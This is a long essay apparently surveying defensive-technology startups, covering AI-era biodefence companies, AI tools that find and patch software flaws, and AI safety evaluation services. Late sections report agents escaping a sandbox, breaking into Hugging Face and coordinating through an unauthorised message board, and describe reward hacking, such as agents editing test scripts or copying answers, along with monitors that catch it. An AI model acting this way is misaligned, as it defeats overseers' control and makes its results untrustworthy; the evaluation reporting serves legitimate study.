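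Rajaniemi calls the plan "defensive co-scaling". The company works with AI developers to find out what new models could help an attacker do, then tries to prepare countermeasures in advance. Because it uses the same models and automated laboratories for this work, a stronger model should speed up the defence as well as the attack. Rajaniemi took inspiration from Buterin but, unlike him, doubts that anyone can build purely defensive capabilities first or that decentralisation alone will keep defenders ahead.

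He also wants funding for defence to grow with AI. Government biodefence budgets can't grow exponentially, so he hopes AI companies and their investors will pay, perhaps through something like catastrophe insurance, because a Covid-scale disaster would cost them so much. This is the least convincing part of the plan so far, because an insurer would have to price a risk nobody can measure, and an AI developer has little reason to buy cover for damage it would never have to pay for. Buterin's proposals on liability would help.

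Red Queen Bio's first products are antibodies. Unlike a vaccine, an antibody drug can start protecting someone almost at once, but protecting a large population takes a lot of it. Giving 100 million people one 300-milligram dose each would take 30 tonnes of antibody. "The tighter they bind, the less of them you need," Eroshenko told the Wall Street Journal. An antibody that worked at a tenth of the dose would reduce the total to 3 tonnes.

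Red Queen Bio's AI models propose antibodies, its scientists grow cells to produce and test them, and the results go back into the models. Its partner, AbTherx, breeds mice that make human antibodies. AbTherx (2026) announced in January that the two companies had obtained their first antibody data from animals in less than three months. That is quick, but there is no evidence from humans yet, and Red Queen Bio plans its first clinical trials for 2027.

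Red Queen Bio is starting with bird flu and other influenza viruses, which makes commercial sense. RQ Bio, a British company with a similar name, raised $115 million in June 2026 for an antibody to prevent flu in vulnerable people, according to BioCentury's *RQ Bio raises $115M to advance long-acting antibody prophylaxis for flu* (2026). That is over three times Red Queen Bio's total funding. If ordinary drug investors will pay that much for a flu antibody, somebody else would probably have built Red Queen Bio's first product anyway. That is less likely for its later targets, which include relatives of Ebola and smallpox, but those have far fewer paying customers.

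Viruses can also escape antibodies. AstraZeneca's Evusheld protected people with weak immune systems from Covid until new variants became resistant to it, and US regulators withdrew it from use in January 2023, about 13 months after authorising it. Combining antibodies that bind to different parts of the virus makes escape harder, but the company then has to develop and manufacture each one.

The company's work on mapping threats is harder to judge from outside. After the launch, some people in AI safety worried that the work might involve gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more dangerous to study it, and complained that the founders would not answer their questions. Others thought it unfair to attack the founders for openly taking on a danger they could have ignored. Red Queen Bio says it never does dangerous gain-of-function research and never makes or isolates dangerous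 pathogens. But a list of what AI models could help an attacker do would be valuable to attackers, so the company can't publish it to prove that the work is sound. An independent reviewer with access to the list would help outsiders judge the work.

### Valthos and early detection

Valthos sells software to detect and identify biological threats. It launched publicly in October 2025 with nine employees and $30 million from the OpenAI Startup Fund, Lux Capital and Founders Fund, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI-Backed Valthos Raises $30 Million to Combat AI-Enabled Biological Threats*. Kathleen McMahon, who used to run the life sciences division of the data company Palantir, founded it with Tess van Stekelenburg of Lux Capital. Van Stekelenburg had spent years looking for a biodefence company to invest in before deciding to start one.

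Valthos's software combines commercial and government data, such as air and wastewater monitoring, and uses AI to identify new threats and assess how dangerous they are. The company is also developing AI systems that update the design of a medical countermeasure as a pathogen changes. It plans to leave manufacturing and distribution to partners such as pharmaceutical companies, according to Infinity Compliance's *OpenAI backs a new venture trying to thwart AI bio attacks*. Those partners would therefore handle the slow stages of vaccine development.

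False alarms are a serious difficulty for any such system. A system that checks 1,000 samples a day and wrongly flags one in 1,000 will raise about one false alarm a day, or about 3,650 in ten years. If one real attack happens in that time, health officials will have learnt to ignore the alarm long before then. A useful product has to produce very few false alarms or make each one easy to check, and buyers should first ask how often false alarms occur and how much work each one takes to check.

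There is little public evidence so far of demand for Valthos's work. Simplify's *Valthos*, a profile on a jobs site, mentions eight open positions and a technical brief from September 2026, but also a search of a government contracts database that month that found none for the company. Such databases can miss subcontracts and secret work. One possible obstacle, according to a Tech in Asia article from the time of the launch that the profile reprints, is that a company needs a special security authorisation before it can handle sensitive US military data on a cloud service.

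It also competes with the non-profit SecureBio, which already runs an early-warning system that its leader, Jeff Kaufman, describes in a talk (jefftk, *Transcript*, 2026). Another competitor is Astromech, which the entrepreneur Ben Lamm and the geneticist George Church were promoting in August 2026. Its AI models use evolutionary history to predict where biology might become dangerous (International Business Times, *Scientists Build an AI 'Early-Warning System' That Could Spot the Next Pandemic*, 2026). Predicting a natural virus from its ancestors is hard, and an engineered virus may not follow the same patterns.

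### Checking DNA orders

Aclid sells software that companies making DNA to order can use to check orders and verify customers' identities. Screening software usually compares the ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a close match, a person checks whether the customer has a good reason to order that sequence.

AI models for designing proteins weaken this method because they can propose a version of a dangerous protein that has a different sequence but does the same job. In a 2025 study in *Science*, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues, including Aclid's founder Kevin Flyangolts, used AI to redesign dozens of dangerous proteins. Existing screening tools missed many of the new versions. After developers improved them, the tools caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the proteins, so they could not tell how many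 of the remaining 3% were dangerous.

Fourth Eon Biosecurity is trying to solve the same problem by predicting what a sequence does, regardless of what it resembles. It is one of the first companies to receive free access to GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's life sciences model, under a programme that began in May 2026. Its chief scientist said only that the company was excited to test the model, so it is too early to tell whether the approach works better.

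Private companies can buy DNA screening today, which gives it a big commercial advantage over countermeasures. But an attacker needs only one manufacturer that doesn't screen, so laws requiring every manufacturer to screen would do more for both safety and Aclid's sales than further improving screening from 97% to 99%.

### Vaccine startups

Alvea is the best-known vaccine startup founded out of concern about catastrophic risk. Its founders came largely from effective altruism. Kaufman recalls that he was introduced to early detection by a list of biosecurity projects co-written by Ethan Alley, who ran Alvea. The company began in late 2021 with a DNA vaccine against the Omicron variant of Covid, which it hoped could be stored at room temperature. It reached a human trial in about six months, which it called a record for a startup.

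As the pandemic went on, most people acquired some immunity and other vaccines became plentiful, so Alvea's founders dropped the vaccine while the trial was still following its volunteers. They looked for other uses for their ability to run trials quickly but found none promising enough to justify the years it would take. In 2023 they closed the company and returned the remaining money to investors. Alvea had shown, as it set out to, that a new company could work very fast, but speed was not enough to succeed in a market that larger competitors had already supplied.

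Panoplia Laboratories is a non-profit that works on protection against many viruses at once. Because it is a non-profit, it needs donors who will keep funding it for years before a product exists, rather than investors who believe it could be worth a billion dollars.

DIOSynVax, a Cambridge company, has gone further with computer-designed antigens. In June 2026, science websites reported that an AI-designed vaccine against a range of coronaviruses had passed its first human trial. According to The First Cohort's *The AI vaccine that passed its first trial three years ago* (2026), the trial involved 39 healthy adults and finished follow-up in September 2023. The researchers described the immune response as "modest" in people who already had substantial immunity. This result was not a failure for a first trial, but it does not show that the vaccine prevents disease.

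The company is also working with Singapore's ACM Biolabs on a needle-free mRNA vaccine against many strains of bird flu. Scrip's *In Brief* reports that the British and Singaporean governments are supporting the project. The field has so far produced two small human trials, one abandoned vaccine and one modest immune response. These results are ordinary for young vaccine companies, most of which fail.

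### A market with few buyers

Hospitals don't buy drugs for diseases that nobody has, so the main customer for a countermeasure against an engineered virus is a government that wants a stockpile. That government may be the only customer, and if it changes its mind, the company can't easily find another.

After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government agreed to buy 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen for $877.5 million, but would pay only on delivery. The vaccine proved unstable, VaxGen missed a deadline to start a trial, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006 before any doses had been delivered. A large drug company could have absorbed the delay, but VaxGen had no other large source of income.

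Companies can lose government funding even when their technology shows promise. In 2024 and 2025, the US government promised Moderna $766 million to develop mRNA vaccines against pandemic influenza. It withdrew in May 2025, on the same day that Moderna announced encouraging early results for its bird flu vaccine and before the wider mRNA cancellations that August. In December, CEPI agreed to contribute up to $54 million to a large trial of the vaccine, about 7% of what the government had promised. This kept the project alive, but few startups would have survived the funding gap.

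The US has continued to fund biodefence since then, but much of the money goes to established organisations. Battelle (2026), a large research contractor, won a contract worth up to $93.3 million to reduce biological threats abroad and at home. ATCC, which stores and supplies biological materials, won $99 million over ten years to manage vaccines and drugs for the military, according to The Biotech Times' *ATCC wins $99m DOW contract to manage military medical countermeasures* (2026). That contract averages less than $10 million a year and pays more for managing products than for inventing them. One exception is Locus Biosciences, which has a contract worth up to $28 million to develop an AI-designed treatment for hospital infections, a product hospitals would have a use for in any year.

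A single government can contain two customers. Under an agreement that NIH (2026) published in September, civilian health officials make the final decision on what a countermeasure for the public should do, and defence officials decide for troops. The two groups may want different products. An army might accept an expensive injection that protects a few thousand soldiers for months, while a health agency needs something cheap enough for everyone, so a startup that can fund only one trial has to choose which customer to serve.

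Britain has plenty of willing suppliers. UKDI's *Biosecurity Frontiers* (2026), a government competition, offered £2 million for five to seven projects. So many companies and researchers applied that UKDI postponed its decisions, and it expected contracts to start in October. A grant of £100,000 to £500,000 can pay for a prototype but not a clinical trial, and it doesn't commit the government to buying the result.

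A government commitment to pay is probably what the companies need most. A government could agree in advance to buy a set number of doses at a set price from any company that meets a published standard, and make the contract expensive to cancel. It could also pay a yearly fee for access to a tested platform, much as a town pays for a fire station between fires. Both would cost taxpayers money in years without a pandemic, when politicians are most eager to cut such spending.

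### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

In October 2026 the British government announced a non-profit, the AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. It will begin with early detection and faster development of vaccines and treatments, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026). It will work with public health agencies and the UK's medicines regulator. Google DeepMind and the British company Basecamp Research will contribute models and expertise.

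The headline figure of £300 million overstates the money available to the lab. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing, credits for using its models and access to the most capable ones. Anthropic is offering up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Stan (2026) points out in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that none of this is cash. The companies presumably value the credits at what they charge customers, which may be well above what the computing costs them. The lab can't use credits to pay nurses or buy sequencing machines. If trials and manufacturing are the slowest steps, the government's £100 million may matter more than the companies' larger contribution.

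Access to the best models is still valuable, and the lab would give at least one large group of defenders the special access that Moulange wanted for them. The lab could help startups by testing their products and introducing them to health agencies, or hurt them by giving away tools they had hoped to sell. The government could make it more likely that startups benefit by letting the lab spend part of its cash on buying from small companies.

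### When AI developers pay for the defence

OpenAI now supports biological defence in several ways. It led Red Queen Bio's seed round, its startup fund invested in Valthos, and it gives approved organisations, including CEPI, access to GPT-Rosalind. A good argument for this support is that a company whose products increase a risk should help pay to reduce it, and that an AI developer knows before anyone else what its next model can do.

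In *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI offers models, evidence and support, and asks governments to fund testing facilities, reform procurement and expand manufacturing. These requests are sensible, but they leave taxpayers to pay for most of the expensive work.

Red Queen Bio has a conflict of interest because OpenAI, its largest known backer, profits from releasing models and supplies the ones the company depends on. Red Queen Bio's job includes finding out how OpenAI's models could help an attacker, and if it found something alarming shortly before a release, it would have to tell OpenAI. A biodefence company also has a reason to exaggerate threats, since frightening ones make it easier to raise money.

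Sam Altman's personal interest adds to the problem. OpenAI's chief executive has invested in HelixNano, which gives him an indirect stake in Red Queen Bio. His gain from the deal could be small. For example, an investor who owns 5% of a parent company that owns 40% of a spin-out has a 2% share of the spin-out, so a deal that adds $50 million to its value is worth $1 million to the investor, which would hardly influence a billionaire. But Altman still runs a company that invested in a business he partly owns, and executives in that position usually declare the interest and leave the decision to people who have none. When Rajaniemi announced the deal, he promised governance that would put the mission ahead of any single partnership, but he did not explain how OpenAI had approved the investment.

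Similar conflicts of interest affect the people who measure the threat. One SecureBio team tests AI models for dangerous biological abilities, while its detection team has taken money from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI and has almost the same board. SecureBio gives the two teams separate leaders and budgets, and the foundation asked to see its conflict-of-interest policies before paying. Still, evaluators might judge OpenAI's models too leniently in the hope of another grant for the detection team.

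The trial with 153 novices also had industry funding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes in *Latest from the FMF* its plan to fund a laboratory study with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention non-profit. A finding that AI gives novices little help suits the forum's members, so the trial's precautions against bias matter. Hong and colleagues registered the main measure before the trial began, did not let the people judging the samples know who had used AI, and did not let the funders control the design. They also published the estimate of a 1.4-fold benefit, which was less convenient for the industry than the main result.

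Red Queen Bio could adopt some of the same precautions. It could agree in advance which findings it must report to a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute, even if its investors object, and it could seek models and money from several competing developers. A fund that all the large developers pay into, with outsiders deciding how to spend it, would go further, because no single developer could then punish a startup for unwelcome findings by withholding investment.

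## AI tools that find and fix software flaws

Software companies can deliver a defence much faster than drug companies can, because a patch costs almost nothing to copy and doesn't need a trial with thousands of volunteers. AI models have also become very good at finding flaws to patch. But people still have to check what the models find, fix it and install the fix, and that work hasn't sped up nearly as much.

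### From the code to an installed patch

Suppose a hospital uses an open-source program to display X-rays. The program sets aside 100 characters for a patient's name but never checks the name's length. A longer name overwrites whatever the computer stored next to it, and an attacker who controls the extra characters may be able to take over the machine.

An AI tool starts by reading the code. Older scanners mostly look for known patterns. Anthropic's *Claude Security is now in public beta* describes a tool that traces how data moves between files. For example, it could follow a name from an incoming X-ray to the place where the program stores it. Analysis is harder when the manufacturer doesn't share its source code. Medical devices typically contain binary code, the form that machines run, which AI models struggle to interpret. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the security company Trail of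 Bits had to build an entirely new system for such devices.

The tool then suggests a possible flaw, but this is still only a guess. Another part of the program may already reject long names, or outsiders may be unable to reach the faulty code.

To confirm the guess, the tool runs a copy of the program on an isolated machine, gives it a harmless name that is too long, and checks whether the program crashes. Requiring a crash means the tool will miss some real flaws that are easy to see in the code but hard to trigger. Without this test, though, it will send people many false reports. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, found that much of the AI-generated code published to demonstrate flaws from 2025 did not work or was fake.

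The next step is to rank the flaws by severity, since nobody can fix everything at once. AI models tend to overrate severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers.

The patch for the X-ray program might be a single line that rejects names longer than 100 characters. A bad patch would block only the name that caused the crash and leave the underlying mistake in place. To test the patch, the tool rebuilds the program, tries the long name again, and runs the project's own tests to check that ordinary X-rays still open.

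A maintainer, often a volunteer, then has to read the report, agree that the flaw is real and accept code that somebody will have to maintain for years. The hospital then has to install the new version. Hospitals and power companies often run customised equipment that they can't easily test patches on, or can't patch at all. Moody's found that even flaws attackers are already using, which should be fixed first, typically take three months to patch (Infosecurity Magazine, *Exploited Vulnerabilities Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody's Finds*, 2026).

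### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge is the best controlled test of the steps that lead to a tested patch. DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the two-year competition with a health research agency. It ended in August 2025, so today's models are much stronger than the ones the teams used. Forty-two teams entered and seven reached the final, where each team's system had to work without human help for about 143 hours, with a budget of $85,000 for computing and $50,000 for language models.

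*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source programs. They wrote most of the flaws by hand so that they would not already be in the AI models' training data. Proof that a flaw was real earned a team up to 2 points, and a working patch earned up to 6. Late answers were worth half as much, and teams with many wrong answers lost points.

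The seven systems together found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

DARPA put the cost at about $152 per successful task, a misleadingly low figure because a task could be as small as judging whether a bug report was correct. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives total spending of $359,000, or about $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. One good system would have cost less, since the seven teams often duplicated each other's work. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who built the systems.

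The final ranking depended heavily on which systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points. Trail of Bits scored 219.4 and Theori 210.7, but their systems stopped working partway through. Another team scored nearly as well as the winner at finding flaws but earned only 14.2 points for patches because its patch-submission software had a bug. The Lacrosse system produced more than 1,200 proofs of the same flaw before it ran out of resources and crashed.

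Zhang and colleagues later tried some basic tools on the same flaws. An ordinary fuzzer, which feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs until something breaks, found 34 of the 63 flaws, including 30 of the 40 in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs. A general coding assistant, given proof of each flaw, wrote correct patches for 33. The researchers estimate that a system that reliably applied such basic methods would have finished in the top three. The advanced AI methods still mattered, since the teams also solved many problems that the basic tools could not.

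People had to check the patches in this follow-up by hand because some passed every automated test but were still wrong. Even in a laboratory, this checking took two person-weeks, which cost far more than the about $340 spent on the AI models.

The competition was also easier than real-world work because the organisers supplied small test programs that gave the systems a way into the code, and nobody had to persuade a maintainer to accept a patch. DARPA afterwards offered the finalists up to $1.4 million to fix real software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and earned $830,000. Persuading power companies and hospitals to use the tools has been harder. A researcher at Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had agreements with "fewer than five" critical infrastructure organisations.

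### What happened outside the laboratory

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) notes that changes in how people report flaws also contributed. Microsoft alone fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, and attributed the volume to language models, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

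Attackers use only a small share of these flaws. VulnCheck's *The 1H 2026 State of Exploitation Report* (2026) puts it at 1.4% for the first half of the year, down from 1.9% a year earlier. The number of flaws that attackers use can still rise while the share falls. For example, if the total grew from 50,000 to 100,000 as the share fell from 1.9% to 1.4%, the number used would rise from 950 to 1,400.

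Organisations with plenty of engineers have done well with AI tools. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude found 22 flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks. Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high severity, which is almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. By May 2026 the security company Palo Alto Networks was including over five times as many patches as usual in a release, according to Anthropic.

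The record for open-source software is less impressive. In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its strongest models for security work. Anthropic also scans open-source projects with Claude and publishes a running count of the results (Anthropic, 2026). These are the numbers for 2 November.

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Claude proposed a flaw | 37,966 |
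| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported it to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
| Maintainers released a patch | 629 |

The stages overlap because 3,225 of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review. Anthropic says human review limits the whole process and that it is still holding back many confirmed flaws because it lacks the capacity to report them.

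VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a much lower count of patched flaws, 217, based on Anthropic's public ledger. Another 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers but not marked as fixed, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). The counts differ, according to *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026), because the 629 includes every flaw that maintainers have patched, whether or not they replied to Anthropic, while the 217 covers only those with the status "fixed" in the ledger.

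Anthropic's count of patched flaws rose from 421 to 629 between September and November. VulnCheck emphasized that the ledger listed only 15 more fixes in that time, but fixing had not stalled as badly as that figure implies. The ledger also leaves out patches that Microsoft, Cisco and other partners make to their own products. The 629 patches still cover only about 12% of the flaws reported. More will follow, since many of the reports were only weeks old.

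Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of findings are real applies only to the 17% of findings that outside firms reviewed, and it counts duplicates and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic's scanning. By early November he had assessed 34 and concluded that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were low-severity. Since late October, curl has required people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly because its maintainers could not keep up with the private reports.

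Careful checking can improve the results. Cornelißen helps run a much smaller AI search for flaws, whose team confirms every finding and attaches evidence before contacting a maintainer. By its own count, the team has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them.

### A queue that keeps growing

Finding more flaws may not help if maintainers can't fix them as fast as they are reported. For example, if maintainers receive 80 valid reports a week and fix 30, the queue grows by 50 a week and reaches 2,600 after a year. If they work through the queue in order, a report that arrives then will wait about 87 weeks.

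| Change | Valid reports a week | Fixes a week | Waiting after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 30 | 2,600 |
| A tool finds twice as many flaws | 160 | 30 | 6,760 |
| A tool halves the work of each fix | 80 | 60 | 1,040 |
| False reports take up half the maintainers' time | 80 | 15 | 3,380 |

Anthropic's real queue grew even faster. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted totals of 1,596 reported flaws and 97 patches on 22 May. From then until 2 November, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 680 separate projects and some are false.

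Fixing the worst flaws first makes a long queue less dangerous, but only if the ratings are accurate. If 10% of the 80 weekly reports are serious, the maintainers can fix all eight and still have time for others. But if a tool marks 90% of them as serious, the maintainers have 72 supposedly urgent reports a week, and the ratings barely help them decide which to fix first.

The flaws in the queue existed before the AI tool found them, so a long queue doesn't necessarily make anyone less safe. It becomes dangerous if attackers steal the list, find the same flaws with similar tools, or read about them before a patch is ready. Security researchers usually publish the details after a fixed period to put pressure on slow companies. Anthropic plans to cut this period to 30 days for serious flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security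 Issues* (2026). A well-staffed company may meet that deadline, but a volunteer with 87 weeks of reports can't unless the tool also supplies nearly finished patches.

### Proving that a program has no such flaw

Formal verification could shorten the queue of flaws by removing a whole class of them at once. Tests can only show that a program handled the inputs somebody tried. A ten-character input with 256 possible values per character has about 1.2 × 10²⁴ versions. A computer checking a billion a second would need 38 million years to try them all. A proof about the code can cover every version without running each one.

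For the X-ray program, the engineers would first write down the exact rule they want to prove, such as "the program never stores more than 100 characters of a name". They would then prove, step by step, that every path through the code obeys this rule. If a path breaks the rule, the proof fails there, which often leads them to the bug.

Methods for proving software correct have existed for decades, but they were too slow for most software. Verifying seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years. Language models greatly reduce the work, and their fabrications matter less here than almost anywhere else, because a small program called a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025).

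Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes a collaboration with the startup Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first fixed bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

The proofs cover less than "123 secure libraries" would suggest. They apply to 239 entry points, the places where test programs feed data into the libraries, and to inputs under 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They also assume a mathematical model of Linux running on RISC-V, a type of chip that few ordinary PCs use. The proofs show that the test programs won't crash or misuse memory under those conditions. They don't rule out other errors, such as an X-ray program showing a doctor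 the wrong patient's image.

This result is still remarkable, because memory errors are among the most dangerous flaws in older software and a proof doesn't leave maintainers with thousands of separate reports to read. Galois' *You Can't Patch Your Way Out of This* argues that security may eventually stop depending on racing to patch the next flaw, though Galois sells this kind of work and so has a reason to be optimistic. For most companies, the hard part will probably be deciding what to prove, since a checker can confirm that a program follows a rule but can't detect that the rule is wrong.

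### Companies and their evidence

Some attacks will still get through, so other startups work on detecting and investigating them. The attacker may also be an AI agent. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents had joined the attack and coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A security team that reads alerts one at a time would struggle against so many attackers.

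Corma trains AI models to detect and respond to attacks. It operated in secret until August 2026, when it announced a $60 million seed round led by venture capital firm Sequoia. *Corma raises $60M from Sequoia, Khosla Ventures* (Forlini, 2026) describes how the company's models search logs and audits for signs of a break-in. Corma says it has cut customers' response times by 94%. But its first model had been in use for only six weeks, and a fast response isn't much good if the model misses the attack or shuts down the wrong computer.

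Corma also tested leading AI models in hundreds of simulated companies. The models first broke in and planted hidden threats, and Corma then asked the same models to find them. *Corma raised $60M from Sequoia to build the defensive AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the attackers succeeded in 88% of the simulations and the defenders caught 12%. These figures add up to 100%, so they may describe a single result. Corma designed the test and sells defensive AI, and hiding something in a large network is easier than finding it, for people as well as AI. Still, the result fits Corma's argument that a model good at writing and breaking code isn't necessarily good at monitoring a network.

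depthfirst raised $40 million for a product that works on an earlier part of the problem, reading customers' code for flaws and suggesting fixes. Its round shows that investors expect companies to pay for this, which is hardly in doubt. To show that it makes customers safer, depthfirst would need to publish how many of its reports turn out to be real, how many flaws its customers fix and how long they take.

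Asymmetric Security raised $4.2 million, much less than the other two, and works on digital forensics, which means working out after a break-in what the intruder did. By the standards of defensive accelerationism, its product is probably the best of the three, because a tool that reconstructs an attack from a company's internal records is less useful to criminals than one that finds new ways in. It helps only after an attack, although a good investigation can stop the same intruder from returning.

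Theori and Trail of Bits have the advantage of a public test, though both systems stopped early. Theori now sells its system, Xint, which has found flaws in widely used databases and in the core of Apple's operating systems. Trail of Bits gives away its system, Buttercup, and has decided not to sell it because doing so would change the company too much. Theorem offers the strongest kind of evidence, since anyone with the proofs and a checker could confirm them. It still has to show that customers will pay for verification as a routine part of writing software.

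### Competing with the AI laboratories

Most of these companies depend on AI models from laboratories that now also sell security products. OpenAI launched a security tool called Aardvark in late 2025. When Anthropic added a vulnerability scanner to its coding tool in February 2026, several security companies' share prices fell, according to TechInformed. In August, Anthropic put Mythos 5, then its strongest model for security work, into its scanner. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) also announced a $35 million fund for open-source security.

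A startup that only sends customers' code to a public AI model and returns a list of flaws will have trouble competing with this. The laboratory gets its model at cost, can use it before anyone else, and can decide how much access its competitors get. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026), customers and partners receive the results of Mythos 5's scans but can't use the model directly. There is a good safety reason for this restriction, since the model could also help attackers, but it also lets Anthropic decide which security companies can offer the best scans.

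Startups still have several advantages, including price. A Trail of Bits director told Cybersecurity Dive that companies might spend $50,000 or $75,000 on a laboratory's model "and not even realize it", then get little useful information. He has a competing tool to promote, but an open-source system does let customers choose a cheaper model. Some customers won't send their code to an AI laboratory, and others need help with equipment for which they have no source code.

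The biggest opportunity is in the steps after a flaw is found. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that experts agree fixing flaws is now the bottleneck. A company that takes 1,000 reports, removes the duplicates, tests the patches on a hospital's own machines and installs them overnight would benefit every time a laboratory released a better flaw-finder. It would need people who understand hospitals and would grow more slowly than a pure software company, so venture investors may like it less.

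### Do these tools favour attackers or defenders?

Good reasons support Buterin's expectation that software will eventually favour defenders. Defenders have the full source code and can consult the people who wrote it, while attackers usually have to wait for the finished product. When defenders fix a flaw in a shared library, everyone who updates benefits. Most importantly, a program that changes slowly has a limited number of flaws to find.

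The figures on attacks so far partly support his side. Attackers had used only 14 of the 1,061 flaws attributed to AI tools by the middle of 2026, or 1.3%, about the same share as for flaws in general (VulnCheck, 2026). If AI were mainly finding easy ways for criminals to break in, the share would probably be higher. But the figures cover only reported flaws. If an attacker finds a flaw with AI and keeps it secret, it isn't counted until a victim notices.

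Attackers don't have to write reports, test patches or wait for approval. Even a patch can help them, because they can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw, then attack everyone who hasn't updated. AI makes that comparison faster, so the three months that organisations often take to install a patch are becoming more dangerous. In a statement quoted by Security Affairs, Anthropic warned that many companies will soon have models as capable as Mythos Preview, and that none has strong enough safeguards against misuse.

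Whether attackers or defenders benefit more from AI probably depends on the software. A browser that updates itself overnight and has hundreds of paid engineers should become safer as AI improves. An infusion pump that nobody has updated in eight years, and whose manufacturer has closed, is likely to become less safe for as long as it stays connected. Thousands of open-source projects fall between these extremes, with only one or two overworked maintainers each. A free scanner may both help and burden those maintainers if it comes without an engineer to fix the flaws it finds.

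Defensive accelerationists would therefore do more good by paying for fixes than by paying for another scanner. Investors prefer scanners because scanners are easier to sell to many customers. Some of the most useful work may need public money instead, such as Trail of Bits' project with the US Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. The project's engineers say it has fixed many vulnerabilities, largely because hospitals and their suppliers took part.

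## Tools and services for AI safety research

Patching software makes it harder to attack but doesn't make AI agents behave better. Other startups sell to people who test, study or verify AI systems. Evaluations show how a model behaves, interpretability software reveals some of what happens inside it, and hardware verification checks where a chip is and what it is running.

### One evaluation, step by step

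Developers train many AI agents by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores each attempt at a task and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An agent can get a high score by fooling the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. This behaviour may spread to other situations. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) mentions Anthropic research from August in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved in more serious ways.

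*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tests whether AI agents cheat on programming problems from a public collection. For each problem, the agent gets a folder containing a file for its solution, a file of test cases with the right answers, and a script that runs the tests. It can read, edit and run everything in the folder. The agent is supposed to write a program that solves the problem, but it can cheat by copying the answers into its program or editing the script so that every solution passes. The researchers also hold back a random 30% of the test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. A program that only reproduces the visible answers will fail these hidden tests.

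The agent should work in a sandbox, a computing environment cut off from real systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from one. A leaky sandbox also makes the result unreliable, because the agent can solve the task with information it shouldn't have. NIST, the US standards institute, calls this "solution contamination". For example, a coding agent might look up the published fix for the bug it is supposed to repair.

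Gabor and colleagues tested three ways to identify runs that involved cheating: hidden test cases, a check for edited test files, and an AI judge that read what the agent had done. They compared these methods with human review. The judge did very well when the cheating was unambiguous, and the hidden test cases added little.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) uses an AI monitor to check the full record of an agent's reasoning and actions for cheating. AISI researchers estimated how much cheating the monitor misses by running it on examples they had found by hand. Because it can miss cases, they treat its results as lower bounds. For example, if a monitor catches 80% of cheating, raises no false alarms and measures a rate of 4%, the true rate is 5%.

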